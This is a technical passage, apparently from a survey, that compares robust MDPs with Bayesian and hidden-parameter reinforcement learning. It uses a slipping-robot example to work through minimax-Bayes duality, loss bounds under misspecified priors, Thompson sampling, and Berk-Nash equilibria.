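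In a 2005 paper quoted in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024), Iyengar thought a fixed unknown kernel was the appropriate model for his scenario, but he used a changing kernel because he considered the fixed version NP-hard. Letting the kernel change can only lower the agent's guaranteed value, so this choice is safe, though possibly too cautious. Iyengar also showed that fixed and changing kernels give the same best worst-case reward when the adversary can pick the probabilities for each state and action independently, as Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) explain in a survey also titled *Robust Markov Decision Processes*.

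The choice does matter for uncertainty sets that tie different states together, as a contextual MDP does. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states and a single action, where the reward is 1 whenever the process stays in the same state and 0 otherwise. One kernel always leads to the first state and the other always leads to the second. Under any fixed mixture of the two, the process stays in the same state at least half the time on average after the first step. An adversary who alternates between the kernels can make the process switch states at every step, which reduces the reward to zero. A guarantee that holds for every fixed context may therefore fail when the context changes.

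### What the agent gains by learning

Another of Grand-Clément's examples shows when learning helps. An agent repeatedly chooses between two actions without knowing which leads to a good state worth 1 and which to a bad state worth 0. After each visit, it returns to the start. If the assignment is fixed, the agent can guess once and be right every time after that. If an adversary can swap the actions before each choice, the agent can't use past results to predict the next one, and it can do no better than toss a coin each time. With a discount factor of 0.9, the learner's expected total is 4.29 in the fixed case, compared with 2.37 for tossing a coin.

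*On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses nearly the same example, with rewards of 1 and $-1$, to show that a policy with memory can beat the value from the robust Bellman equation. In both versions the agent gains because the adversary has fewer options. A hidden-parameter model similarly restricts the environment by giving most of the probability to paths on which the parameter persists.

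A simple adaptive rule shows the size of the gain on a 1,000-step trip across the floor. The robot takes 20 fast steps as a test. If it slips at most five times, it goes fast for the rest of the trip; otherwise, it goes carefully. The table gives the average reward per step on floors that stay the same throughout the trip.

| Slip probability | Always careful | Test, then commit | Robot that knows the floor |
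|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (dry) | 0.5 | 1.588 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.628 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 (wet) | 0.5 | 0.480 | 0.5 |

On longer trips the test takes up a smaller share of the time, and the robot can run a longer, more accurate one, so its average on a dry floor approaches 1.6. The uncertainty set included all three floors from the start, and the adaptive robot earns more because it stops treating a dry floor as wet.

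The adaptive rule is slightly worse by the robust standard. Its lowest average for any slip probability between 0.1 and 0.5 is about 0.478, whereas always stepping carefully guarantees 0.5. No policy can beat 0.5 on a wet floor, so learning cannot improve the worst case here. The adaptive rule is better only on measures that also count the easier floors, such as the average over a prior or the regret.

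The rule also leaves the robot unprotected if the floor changes after the test. If the floor is dry during the test and wet afterwards, the robot almost always commits to going fast and earns about 0.04 per step. A filter that allows for switching would detect the change within a few slips, but it would still lose some reward each time, while the robust robot loses none.

Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, measure the gain from adapting within a given uncertainty set. They compute a few policies in advance, each suited to part of the set, and use a simple rule to choose among them after deployment. For each environment in the set, they compare the best of these policies with the policy that would be optimal there. The largest shortfall across the set is the robust regret.

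Their opening example is an actuator with an unknown slip level $p$ between 0 and 1. The agent picks a calibration $c$ from $0, \tfrac18, \dots, 1$ and succeeds with probability $1-(p-c)^2$. The best single choice, $\tfrac12$, has a robust regret of $\tfrac14$. Over the same range of $p$, three calibrations, at 0, $\tfrac12$ and 1, lower the regret to $\tfrac1{16}$, and five evenly spaced ones lower it to $\tfrac1{64}$.

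In a simulated data centre with uncertain cooling and air pressure, where the highest possible return was 2,080, the regret fell from 14.28 with one policy to 3.86 with two and 0.80 with ten. Engelen and colleagues estimated these figures from 1,000 sampled environments, so the true worst-case regret may be higher. They also assumed that the agent already knows which policy is best. When it had to find the best of ten policies by trial, only about half the runs had identified it after 10,000 trials of 100 steps each. By then the recommended policy was nearly as good as the best, but the agent had taken a million steps in an environment that stayed fixed throughout.

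### The case for wider coverage

The best argument that hidden-parameter models cover more is that enlarging a fixed uncertainty set can lower reward in easy conditions, which gives the designer a reason to keep the set small. Suppose the set contains slip probabilities from 0.1 to 0.3. A fast step is then worth at least 0.8, so the robust robot always goes fast and earns 1.6 per step on a dry floor. If the designer extends the set to 0.5 to protect against wet floors, the robot always goes carefully and earns 1.1 less per step on the dry floor.

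Widening the range lowers the adaptive rule's average much less. If the slip probability may be anything from 0 to 1, the robot slips on every fast step on the worst floor. It loses 40 during the test, goes carefully for the other 980 steps, and averages 0.45. Extending the range from 0.1–0.5 to 0–1 therefore lowers the rule's worst average from 0.478 to 0.45 and leaves its average on a dry floor unchanged at 1.588. A designer who would have left oil out of a robust set can include it here with little loss of reward. This works because the test is short, a slip does no lasting harm, and the floor stays the same after the test.

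A prior can also include infinitely many contexts. If the $k$-th context on a list gets probability $1/(k(k+1))$, every context has positive probability and the probabilities sum to one. Ren and colleagues' stick-breaking prior would have the same property if its upper limit $K$ were removed. For continuous parameters, a Dirichlet prior over unrestricted kernels gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of every kernel. A robust design over all possible kernels would usually be useless, because the adversary could make every action lead to the worst state.

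The most general argument for broader coverage is that a hidden state can represent any kind of change, since all non-stationary MDPs are special cases of POMDPs, as Xie and colleagues point out. But the agent has to act on a particular prior, which may give very little or no weight to the right model.

Giving every sequence equal weight doesn't solve the problem either, because a prior helps the agent learn only if it favours some sequences over others. If the floor starts dry or wet with equal probability and then switches with probability 0.5 at every step, all $2^{1000}$ sequences are equally likely, and the past carries no information about the next step. The robot's belief stays at 0.5, a fast step always looks worth 0.8, and the robot goes fast for the whole trip. If the floor is in fact always wet, the robot earns nothing on average, even though its prior included the true sequence.

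### What each path costs

For prediction, this cost has an exact upper bound. Let $\mu$ be the true environment, including its path of changes, let $w$ be its prior weight, and let $\xi$ be the Bayesian mixture. The mixture is a sum of non-negative terms, one of which is $w\mu$, so $\xi(x) \ge w\,\mu(x)$ for every sequence of observations $x$, given the actions the agent took. Taking logarithms gives

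$$-\ln \xi(x) \;\le\; -\ln \mu(x) + \ln\frac{1}{w}.$$

The left side is the agent's total log loss, and the first term on the right is the loss of a predictor given the environment and its path from the start. The agent's loss therefore exceeds that predictor's by at most $\ln(1/w)$ nats, however long the run is. A nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. In the list of contexts above, the millionth has a weight of about $10^{-12}$, so if it is the true one, the extra loss is at most about 27.6 nats. If $w$ is zero, the bound is infinite and guarantees nothing.

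For a changing floor, $w$ is the weight of one path. Suppose the model's switching probability is 0.005 and the floor switches five times in 1,000 steps. The path's weight is $0.005^5 \times 0.995^{995}$, so

$$\ln\frac1w = 5\ln\frac{1}{0.005} + 995\ln\frac{1}{0.995} \approx 26.5 + 5.0 = 31.5 \text{ nats},$$

or about 0.03 per step. An unknown starting floor adds at most another 0.7 if dry and wet are equally likely at first. Most of the cost comes from not knowing when the switches occur. There are about 8 trillion ways to place five switches in 1,000 steps, and the logarithm of that number is 29.7.

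| Switches in 1,000 steps | Cost if the model's switching probability is 0.005 | Cost if it is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 nats | 51.3 nats |
| 5 | 31.5 nats | 66.0 nats |
| 50 | 269.7 nats | 198.5 nats |

A drift law that allows frequent switches gives more weight to paths with many switches and less to paths with few. No law can give every path a large weight, because the weights must add up to one.

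The actual loss can be well below the bound because the derivation counts only one path. Paths that switch a step earlier or later predict almost the same observations and also contribute to the mixture. The bound still shows how drift differs from a fixed parameter. With a fixed parameter, the bound on total loss doesn't grow with the length of the trip, so the average loss per step falls towards zero. If the floor keeps switching at a steady rate, the bound does grow with the length of the trip, because the agent has to discover each new switch.

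### Good predictions and irreversible mistakes

A bound on prediction loss does not limit how much reward the agent loses, partly because the bound applies only to the actions the agent takes. A robot that always steps carefully can predict the results of those steps perfectly and still lose 1.1 in reward per step on a dry floor.

The other reason is that some mistakes are permanent. Suppose the robot must choose at the start between a level corridor, which earns 0.5 per step, and a ramp to a better route, which earns 1.6. If the ramp is icy, the robot slides into a stairwell it can't leave and earns nothing from then on. The prior gives ice a probability of 0.1. The ramp is therefore worth $0.9 \times 1.6 = 1.44$ per step on average, and the Bayes-optimal robot takes it.

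If the ramp is icy, the robot slides and incurs $\ln 10 = 2.3$ nats of prediction loss. It then knows exactly where it is and correctly predicts zero reward at every step, so its total prediction loss stays at 2.3 nats however long the trip lasts. But compared with taking the corridor, it loses 500 in reward over 1,000 steps and 500,000 over a million. If the robot could climb straight out and take the corridor instead, it would incur the same 2.3 nats of prediction loss but lose very little reward.

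A robust design whose uncertainty set contains both ramps would take the corridor. The Bayesian robot's prior also included the icy ramp, with substantial weight, but that didn't protect it. A prediction bound gives a guarantee on reward only under further assumptions, in particular that the agent tries the actions that matter and can recover from the results.

### The prior that matches a set

The two approaches are also mathematically connected. A robust problem over a set of environments is equivalent, under certain conditions, to a Bayesian problem with the worst possible prior on that set. Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, treat the choice of prior as a game. Nature picks a prior $\beta$ over the environments, the agent picks a policy $\pi$, and neither sees the other's choice. The Bayesian regret is

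$$L(\pi,\beta) = \sum_{\mu} \beta(\mu)\,\bigl[\,U^*(\mu) - U(\pi,\mu)\,\bigr],$$

where $U(\pi,\mu)$ is the expected total reward of the policy in environment $\mu$ and $U^*(\mu)$ is the best possible total there. Their theorem states that

$$\max_\beta \min_\pi L(\pi,\beta) \;=\; \min_\pi \max_\beta L(\pi,\beta).$$

For a given policy, the prior that maximises the regret can put all its weight on the worst environment. The right side is therefore the lowest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve over the set, and the left side is the regret of a Bayes-optimal agent under the least favourable prior. The same equality holds for total reward. The equality requires a finite set of MDPs, finitely many states and actions, a known reward function, a fixed finite horizon, and policies that may use the history and randomise.

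In the two-step trip, a robot that knew whether the floor was dry or wet would earn 3.2 on a dry floor and 1.0 on a wet one.

| Plan | Regret on a dry floor | Regret on a wet floor |
|---|---|---|
| Careful twice | 2.2 | 0 |
| Fast first, then fast again only if it didn't slip | 0.11 | 0.75 |
| A random choice: the second plan with probability 0.775, the first otherwise | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The random choice has the lowest worst-case regret. The matching prior puts $P(\text{dry})$ at about 0.264, where the two plans are equally good. Both pure plans are optimal for this prior, but each does worse than the mixture on one of the floors, so a designer can't just find the worst-case prior and use any policy that is optimal for it. Kleine Buening and colleagues give the same warning.

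If the designer scores policies by total reward instead of regret, a worst-case prior puts all its probability on a wet floor. The best response to that prior is to step carefully twice, which is the robust design. Kleine Buening and colleagues concentrate on regret because, under total reward, an unrestricted nature could pick environments in which every reward is zero, so that all policies score the same.

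The theorem can also cover drift. In a trip of fixed length, there are finitely many sequences of dry and wet floors, and each becomes an ordinary MDP once the clock is part of the state. Nature's prior is then a distribution over these sequences, with weight only on those in the uncertainty set.

Bongole, Gouverneur and colleagues (2024) extend the result for regret to infinite families in *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality*. Their theorem again assumes a finite horizon. It also requires a compact parameter space, which for a range of numbers means bounded and including its endpoints. The regret must be bounded and, for each policy, continuous in the parameter. Slip probabilities from 0.1 to 0.5 meet these conditions on any trip of fixed length. Nature must be free to choose any prior over the parameters, so the theorem doesn't settle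 whether the equality holds when nature may use only Dirichlet priors, a question Kleine Buening and colleagues had left open.

Finding the worst-case prior is harder than proving that it exists. An earlier paper, *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret* (Androulakis and Dimitrakakis, 2014), proposed giving every policy a weight and raising the weights of those that do well against nature's latest choice. The method's regret grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of policies, but the method has to evaluate each one. The floor problem has six deterministic plans for two steps, 42 for three, and more than three million for five. Androulakis and Dimitrakakis concluded that the approach seemed achievable for small problems but that no useful procedure existed for larger ones.

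### Experiments with worst-case priors

Kleine Buening and colleagues tested whether worst-case priors produce better policies than the uniform priors that designers often choose when they know little. Their first experiment used bandits whose arms give a reward of 0 or 1, because the Bayes-optimal policy can be computed exactly for them. Regret was highest when the prior made the arms look alike and gave little information about either. With two arms and a discount factor of 0.9, the worst prior they found was about Beta(0.8, 0.8) for each arm, which puts slightly more weight on extreme success rates than the uniform Beta(1, 1). With more arms or a higher discount factor, the worst prior shifted towards less extreme rates, so no single "uninformative" prior is the cautious choice for every problem.

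The second experiment used small sets of randomly generated MDPs and a horizon of five steps, short enough to compute optimal policies exactly. The search for the worst-case prior repeatedly computed the best policy at a central prior and discarded the part of the prior space where the worst one could not lie. With two MDPs, the resulting minimax policy had the same regret whichever one was true, like the random choice in the floor example. Across five sets of 16 MDPs, the minimax policy had a significantly lower worst-case regret than the policy that is optimal for a uniform prior.

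Their third experiment used infinitely many MDPs, each with five states, two actions and 1,000 steps. They could not compute exact solutions, so they alternated gradient steps on the policy and a Dirichlet prior, a procedure with no convergence guarantee in this setting. They compared the resulting minimax policy with the best responses they had computed to the uniform prior and to the approximate worst-case prior. They tested these policies on environments drawn from six priors: the uniform one, the worst-case one, two blends of these, one over deterministic MDPs, and one that always gave a standard test problem called Chain. Overall, the minimax policy was the most robust across the six priors.

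These problems are tiny, the environment never changed during a run, and the tests varied only how likely the environments were. Even the deterministic MDPs and Chain have five states and two actions, and a Dirichlet prior gives every neighbourhood of them positive probability. The results are evidence that a worst-case prior protects against wrong weights within a family, but no test used an environment outside it.

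## What goes wrong when the prior is wrong or omits the truth?

Suppose the robot crosses a different floor every day, and 30% of the floors are dry. A designer who has seen only a few floors may estimate 20%, which gives the robot the right list of floor types with the wrong probabilities. A designer who has never seen an oil spill will leave oily floors off the list. If only the probabilities are wrong, we can bound the loss in performance in advance from the size of the error. We have no such bound when a floor type is missing, and more evidence may only make the robot more confident in a wrong answer.

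### The cost of wrong probabilities

Let $w(\mu)$ be the true prior, meaning the frequency with which environment $\mu$ actually occurs, and let $w'(\mu)$ be the agent's prior. The total-variation distance $\varepsilon$ between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of environments. For floors that are dry 30% of the time and a robot that assumes 20%, it is 0.1. If a task lasts $H$ steps and each reward lies between 0 and 1, the expected total reward $U(\pi,\mu)$ of a policy lies between 0 and $H$. Its average over the true prior is

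$$J_w(\pi) = \sum_\mu w(\mu)\,U(\pi,\mu).$$

Replacing $w$ with $w'$ moves a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability from some environments to others, and this changes the average by at most $H\varepsilon$ for any policy. If $\pi^*$ is Bayes-optimal for the true prior and $\pi'$ is Bayes-optimal for the agent's prior, then

$$J_w(\pi^*) \;\le\; J_{w'}(\pi^*) + H\varepsilon \;\le\; J_{w'}(\pi') + H\varepsilon \;\le\; J_w(\pi') + 2H\varepsilon .$$

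The middle step holds because $\pi'$ is the best policy for $w'$. An agent that plans perfectly with the wrong prior therefore loses at most $2H\varepsilon$ on average. With ten steps and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the loss is at most 0.2 out of a possible 10. Once $\varepsilon$ reaches one half, the bound is uninformative, since no policy can lose more than $H$.

In *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks*, Rimon, Tamar and Adler (2022) prove a bound of the same form, also linear in the number of steps. They measure the error in the prior with the $L_1$ norm, which is twice the total-variation distance, so their bound is twice as large as the one above.

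The constant 2 cannot be improved in general. Suppose a robot must choose between two doors and cannot come back. In some buildings the left door leads to a reward of 1 per step and the right door to nothing, and in the others the rewards are swapped. The robot's prior gives the two kinds of building equal probability, and the robot breaks the tie by going right. If the left door is really the good one in 51% of buildings, then $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and over ten steps the robot earns 4.9 on average instead of the 5.1 it would earn by going left.

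In most problems, a wrong prior reduces the reward by less than the bound. On the two-step floor, the average reward of a step lies between 0 and 1.6, so the bound for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is $1.6 \times 2 \times 2 \times 0.1 = 0.64$. The robot that puts $P(\text{dry})$ at 0.2 takes two careful steps and earns 1.0. With the correct value of 0.3, it would have tested the floor and earned 1.102, so the mistake loses 0.102, about a sixth of the bound.

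The bound applies to an average over many environments, and the loss in any one of them can be far larger. An average loss of 0.1 can come from losing all 10 in an environment that comes up once in a hundred tasks. The agent's prior could give that environment zero probability, since the derivation doesn't require the two priors to have the same support. But if the agent meets only one environment and its prior omits it, then $\varepsilon = 1$ and the bound is useless.

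Making $\varepsilon$ small requires data. Rimon and colleagues estimate the prior from $n$ training environments by placing a narrow bell curve over each one and adding the curves up. If the true prior is a Lipschitz function of $d$ parameters, meaning that its slope is limited, their bound on the loss shrinks like $(\log n / n)^{1/(2+d)}$. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the bound takes 8 times as many training environments with one parameter and about 4,000 times as many with ten. This favours a hidden parameter with few dimensions over an unrestricted transition kernel. The bound also assumes that the training environments come from the same distribution as the ones the agent will face, an assumption that drift tends to violate.

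### Why Thompson sampling can lose more

In *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021) ask the same question about Thompson sampling by comparing a sampler that uses the wrong prior with one that uses the right prior. If mean rewards lie between 0 and 1, their expected total rewards differ by at most $2H^2\varepsilon$. The paper proves this for bandits and extends it to POMDPs. With ten steps and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 2, ten times the bound for the Bayes-optimal agent. The Thompson sampling bound becomes uninformative when $\varepsilon$ reaches $1/(2H)$, which is 0.05 for ten steps and 0.0005 for a thousand.

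The extra factor of $H$ comes from comparing the samplers action by action. At each step, the two posteriors differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ on average, so the samplers choose different actions with probability at most $2\varepsilon$. The probability that they differ at least once over the whole task is therefore at most $2H\varepsilon$, and a single different action can change everything that follows, reducing the total reward by up to $H$.

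The Bayes-optimal agent may behave quite differently under two similar priors, but its policy is still the best one for a prior close to the truth, so it can lose only a little expected reward. The derivation of this result therefore doesn't compare actions. It fails for Thompson sampling because its middle step requires a policy that maximises expected reward under its own prior, which Thompson sampling doesn't do.

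Simchowitz and colleagues also show that the square of $H$ is unavoidable in the worst case. They construct a bandit with many ordinary arms, one of which gives a reward of almost 1 while the others give almost nothing. There is also a special arm, which with probability $\varepsilon$ gives a reward of 1 and is the best arm. Otherwise its reward is very small, but the exact amount reveals which ordinary arm is the good one. At each step, a sampler with the right prior picks the special arm with probability about $\varepsilon$, because it might be the best. Once it has tried that arm, it can choose a high-reward arm at every later step, so its total reward is about $\varepsilon H^2/2$. The wrong prior differs only in giving the special arm no chance of being best. A sampler with this prior never tries the special arm, has to guess among the ordinary ones, and gets almost no reward.

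With 100 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the sampler with the right prior earns just under 5. Under either prior, an agent that planned ahead would pull the special arm first for the information and earn about 99. The example therefore depends on a weakness of Thompson sampling that the correct prior hardly fixes. If we swap the two priors, so that the special arm is in fact never the best, the sampler with the wrong prior earns more, because its prior gives that arm some chance of being best and so it sometimes pulls it and gets the information. A wrong prior can thus raise a sampler's average reward, which it can never do for a Bayes-optimal agent.

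The wrong prior hardly affects Thompson sampling on the two-step floor. With $P(\text{dry})$ at 0.2 instead of 0.3, its expected total falls from 1.002 to 0.999, whereas the Bayes-optimal robot's falls from 1.102 to 1.0. Thompson sampling loses less because it made little use of its prior in the first place. The two bounds rank worst cases rather than typical ones.

Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024), in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, note that mistaken beliefs can keep an agent from collecting the data that would correct them. They nevertheless prove a regret bound for Thompson sampling that grows at worst linearly with the number of steps. Their version replaces the prior with a network trained to predict outcomes, and the bound depends on the network's prediction error on past data. This result is compatible with Simchowitz and colleagues' example,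 where the loss grows with $H^2$ only while $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/H$, and so never exceeds $H$. The two papers also use different measures of error. In the example, the wrong prior assigns probability zero to a reward of 1 from the special arm, which does occur. This error is only $\varepsilon$ in total variation, but it makes the expected log loss infinite.

Some Bayesian methods are more sensitive to errors in the prior than Thompson sampling. Simchowitz and colleagues mention a rule that always picks a particular action if the prior gives it any chance of being best, so an arbitrarily small change in the prior can reverse the agent's behaviour. For methods that base each action on $n$ samples from the posterior, their bound is $2nH^2\varepsilon$. Taking more samples usually improves planning but weakens this guarantee.

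Their experiments show that the bound may have little to do with performance. One test had 20 arms, 16 possible tasks and ten steps per episode. Four of the arms could quickly identify the task, but none was ever the best arm. With the right prior, a look-ahead method called knowledge gradient, which values an action for what it reveals, did much better than every version of Thompson sampling, including the one with the right prior. Thompson sampling never pulled the identifying arms. The true prior put 90% of its weight on four tasks. When given a uniform prior instead, knowledge gradient still began with an identifying arm, but it chose among the four at random instead of nearly always taking the most useful one. The distance between these two priors is 0.65, so neither of the bounds above would have been informative.

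### When a grain of truth is enough

The bounds on total loss grow with the length of the task, but a longer task also gives the agent more time to correct its prior. If the prior gives the true environment any positive probability $w$ (a "grain of truth"), the total prediction loss has the finite bound $\ln(1/w)$ from the previous section, and enough informative data will move the agent's belief to the true environment.

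The floor example shows how fast this can happen. On a dry floor, each fast step raises the logarithm of the odds of "dry" by

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.368$$

on average. A robot that starts with $P(\text{dry}) = 0.01$ needs about 10 fast steps to reach the threshold of 0.3125, above which fast steps look worthwhile. Starting from one in a million, it needs about 35. Making the grain ten thousand times smaller thus costs only 25 more steps.

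This reasoning has two gaps. The first is that short tasks may leave too little time to learn. A ten-step trip ends before even the robot that started at 0.01 has corrected its belief. Simchowitz and colleagues give the example of a news site that can make only a few recommendations before a new visitor leaves. They call the usual grain-of-truth argument "rather uninformative" for such short tasks, so they bound the loss in terms of $\varepsilon$ instead.

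The robot's choice of actions is also a problem, because the 10 steps have to be fast, and a robot that looks only one step ahead takes no fast steps at $P(\text{dry}) = 0.01$. In an early comparison, *A Greedy Approximation of Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Probably Optimistic Transition Model* (Kawaguchi and Araya-López, 2013) found a trade-off between relying on the prior and exploring. Its method, which explores less than the competing methods, did better than they did when the prior was not seriously misleading and worse when it was.

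The loss can also persist because the agent returns to the wrong prior in every task. In another of Simchowitz and colleagues' tests, an agent played 10,000 episodes of ten steps each with six arms. The arms formed two groups of three, with a correlation of 0.9 between mean rewards within each group, so a good result from one arm suggested that the others in its group were good too. A sampler that assumed independent arms with equal means restarted from that assumption in every episode, and it performed worse than the sampler with the right prior throughout. Versions that estimated the prior from earlier episodes soon overtook it. One that learned only the means and kept assuming independence levelled off well below the correct sampler, while one that also learned the correlations came close to matching it.

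Learning the prior in this way works only if the true prior belongs to the family the agent is fitting. For independent Beta priors, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the number of episodes needed to reach error $\varepsilon$ grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the error takes four times as many episodes. When there are many dimensions, this approach needs much less data than Rimon and colleagues' method, because the designer assumes the shape of the prior.

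### What a Bayesian learns when the truth is missing

If the prior omits the true environment, none of these guarantees applies to it. Jeon and Van Roy (2024) argue in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* that this is usual in machine learning. Performance keeps improving as researchers train larger models on more data, which suggests that the real process is more complex than any of the models.

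When the prior omits the truth, repeated independent observations still concentrate the belief on whichever of the prior's models have the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. The statistician Robert Berk proved this in 1966, and Ghosh (2025) explains the result in *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning*. How the prior divided its probability among the models it includes does not affect which ones have the smallest divergence.

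For a fast step with true slip probability $p$ and a model that predicts $r$, the divergence is

$$D(p\,\|\,r) = p\ln\frac{p}{r} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-r}.$$

The divergence equals the average extra log loss per step from predicting $r$ instead of $p$. So after $n$ fast steps, the log-odds between "wet" and "dry" have moved by about $n$ times the difference between the two models' divergences. Even a small difference eventually outweighs any prior that gives both models positive probability.

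Suppose that the true slip probability is 0.3, halfway between the dry floor's 0.1 and the wet floor's 0.5. The divergence is 0.082 from "wet" and 0.154 from "dry", so each fast step raises the log odds of "wet" by 0.071 on average. If the odds start even and an operator makes the robot take 1,000 fast steps, the odds of "wet" will reach about $10^{31}$ to 1. A robot that chooses its own steps by the one-step rule will also eventually switch to careful steps for good. But a fast step on this floor is worth 0.8, so the robot forgoes 0.3 with each careful step.

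The same robot would have done better without learning. At even odds between "dry" and "wet", it correctly predicts a slip with probability 0.3 and values a fast step at 0.8. But its model assumes that the floor is either dry or wet for the entire trip, and neither floor produces slips 30% of the time. Updating by Bayes' rule therefore moves its belief away from even odds and toward one of the two.

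A changing floor can cause the same error even if the model includes both floors, because the model leaves out the possibility of switching between them. If the floor is dry half the time and wet half the time, fast steps again slip 30% of the time in the long run. A robot whose model assumes a fixed floor counts slips but ignores their order, so after many fast steps it becomes certain that the floor is wet. It then gets 1.1 less reward than it could on every step when the floor is dry.

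### When a missing truth does no harm

Leaving the true floor out of the prior does no harm if the best action under the nearest model is also best on the true floor. The robot comes to believe the floor is "dry" if the true slip probability is below about 0.27 and "wet" if it is above. Fast steps are better than careful ones up to a slip probability of 0.375, so the robot settles on the wrong action only if the true probability is between about 0.27 and 0.375.

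| True slip probability | Divergence from "dry" | Divergence from "wet" | What the robot settles on | True value of a fast step | Loss per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.044 | 0.193 | Fast | 1.2 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.154 | 0.082 | Careful | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.311 | 0.020 | Careful | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.8 (oil) | 1.363 | 0.193 | Careful | −1.2 | 0 |

How well the nearest model fits doesn't reliably predict the loss. The nearest model fits the oily floor more than twice as badly as it fits the floor with a slip probability of 0.3, yet the error on the oily floor causes no loss. The robot mistakes the oily floor for a wet one, and stepping carefully is right on both.

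Ghosh gives an example in which even the estimate is right. An agent follows a quantity that carries over part of its value from one period to the next and receives a random shock each time. The agent wrongly assumes that the shocks are Gaussian, so the truth is outside its model. In the long run it still correctly infers how much of the value carries over. An error in the model matters only if it concerns something the decision depends on.

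### When the agent's actions select the evidence

In Berk's theorem, the data arrive regardless of what the learner does. An agent that acts on its beliefs also determines which data it sees, so beliefs and behaviour have to be worked out together. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, do this with a concept they call Berk-Nash equilibrium. Let $m(s,a)$ be the long-run share of time that the agent spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. The distance from the true kernel $P$ to the model with parameter $\theta$ is then the weighted divergence

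$$K(m,\theta) = \sum_{s,a} m(s,a)\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,T(\cdot \mid s,a;\theta)\bigr).$$

A policy and its long-run shares $m$ form a Berk-Nash equilibrium if the policy produces those shares in the true environment and is optimal for an agent that holds some belief and never revises it. That belief must put all its probability on parameters that minimise $K(m,\theta)$.

The weights matter because the nearest model depends on where the agent goes. Suppose the floor is wet by the door, with a slip probability of 0.5, and dry elsewhere, with a slip probability of 0.1. The robot assumes a single slip probability for the whole room, which could take any value. If it takes a quarter of its fast steps by the door, the closest value is the average, 0.2, and it goes fast everywhere, losing 0.5 on each step by the door. If it takes three quarters of its fast steps by the door,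 the closest value is 0.4, and it switches to careful steps everywhere, losing 1.1 on each step elsewhere.

Two of Esponda and Pouzo's examples show how an agent's choices can sustain its error. In one, a worker decides which wage offers to accept. She is more likely to lose her job when new jobs are scarce, but she assumes the two are unrelated. She therefore does much of her searching in bad times, concludes that offers are rarer than they are, and accepts wages that are too low. In the other, an agent decides how much income to invest. Shocks to its preferences and to productivity tend to occur together, but the agent believes they are independent. It invests more when productivity is low, which makes returns look poor, so it ends up investing too little. The direction of an error is not always easy to predict. In a third example, a shop owner ignores the effect of today's sales on tomorrow's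 demand, and Esponda and Pouzo show that this does not necessarily lead to higher prices.

On the floor with a slip probability of 0.3, the robot's only equilibrium is to always step carefully. Any share of fast steps would make "wet" the nearest model, and a robot that is certain of "wet" takes no fast steps. But always stepping carefully is also an equilibrium on a dry floor. Careful steps fit both models equally well, so the robot may hold any belief, including one pessimistic enough to keep it careful.

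Esponda and Pouzo offer a way to separate these two errors, which have different causes. Their *perfect* Berk-Nash equilibrium keeps only behaviour that would persist under a little experimentation. If the robot on the dry floor took even a tiny share of fast steps, the evidence would favour "dry", correcting its wrong probabilities, and the robot would speed up. Its caution came only from a lack of testing. On the floor with a slip probability of 0.3, the same tests would favour "wet" and confirm the mistake, because the model does not include that floor and exploration cannot add it.

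The theory describes where behaviour can settle but does not show that it always will. The equilibrium also treats the belief as fixed, although a real Bayesian agent would take future learning into account. Esponda and Pouzo justify this simplification for agents that are impatient enough, and for patient agents that see nothing left to learn. For other agents it may fail, because experimenting can have negative value when actions change the state. When the state is fixed, the value of acting depends only on the belief, and more information never lowers that value on average. But if the state changes, the agent gets new information together with a new state, and the combination may be worth less than what the agent would have had with its old belief.

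Esponda and Pouzo proved that an equilibrium exists when there are finitely many states and actions. Anderson, Duanmu and colleagues (2023) extended the result to continuous states and actions, under further conditions, in *On Existence of Berk-Nash Equilibria in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, because many economic problems involve continuous quantities such as income. Ghosh derived an upper limit on how much the agent loses in the long run compared with an agent whose model includes the truth.

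### Certain of the wrong thing

An agent's model may also be right about everything the agent measures but wrong about the costs of its actions. Suppose fast steps slip with probability 0.1, as on a dry floor, but a fifth of the slips throw the robot against a machine and cost 100 instead of 2. The robot counts its slips but never sees the repair bill, and its model fixes the cost of every slip at 2.

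After 100 fast steps from even odds, the odds of "dry" are typically about $10^{16}$ to 1. The robot values a fast step at 1.6 and goes fast for the rest of the trip. The true value is

$$0.9 \times 2 - 0.08 \times 2 - 0.02 \times 100 = -0.36,$$

so it loses 0.36 a step, whereas careful steps would have earned it 0.5. If the robot did observe the cost, Bayes' rule would give no answer at all, because both of its models give a loss of 100 probability zero.

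In this case learning makes things worse. A robot that began with $P(\text{dry}) = 0.2$ and looked one step ahead would never test the floor, so it would avoid the damage because of its unfounded pessimism. If a designer added an exploration bonus to correct that pessimism, the robot would run into the machine. A robust robot with the same two floors in its uncertainty set would also step carefully and avoid the damage, but only by luck, since its set doesn't include the machine either.

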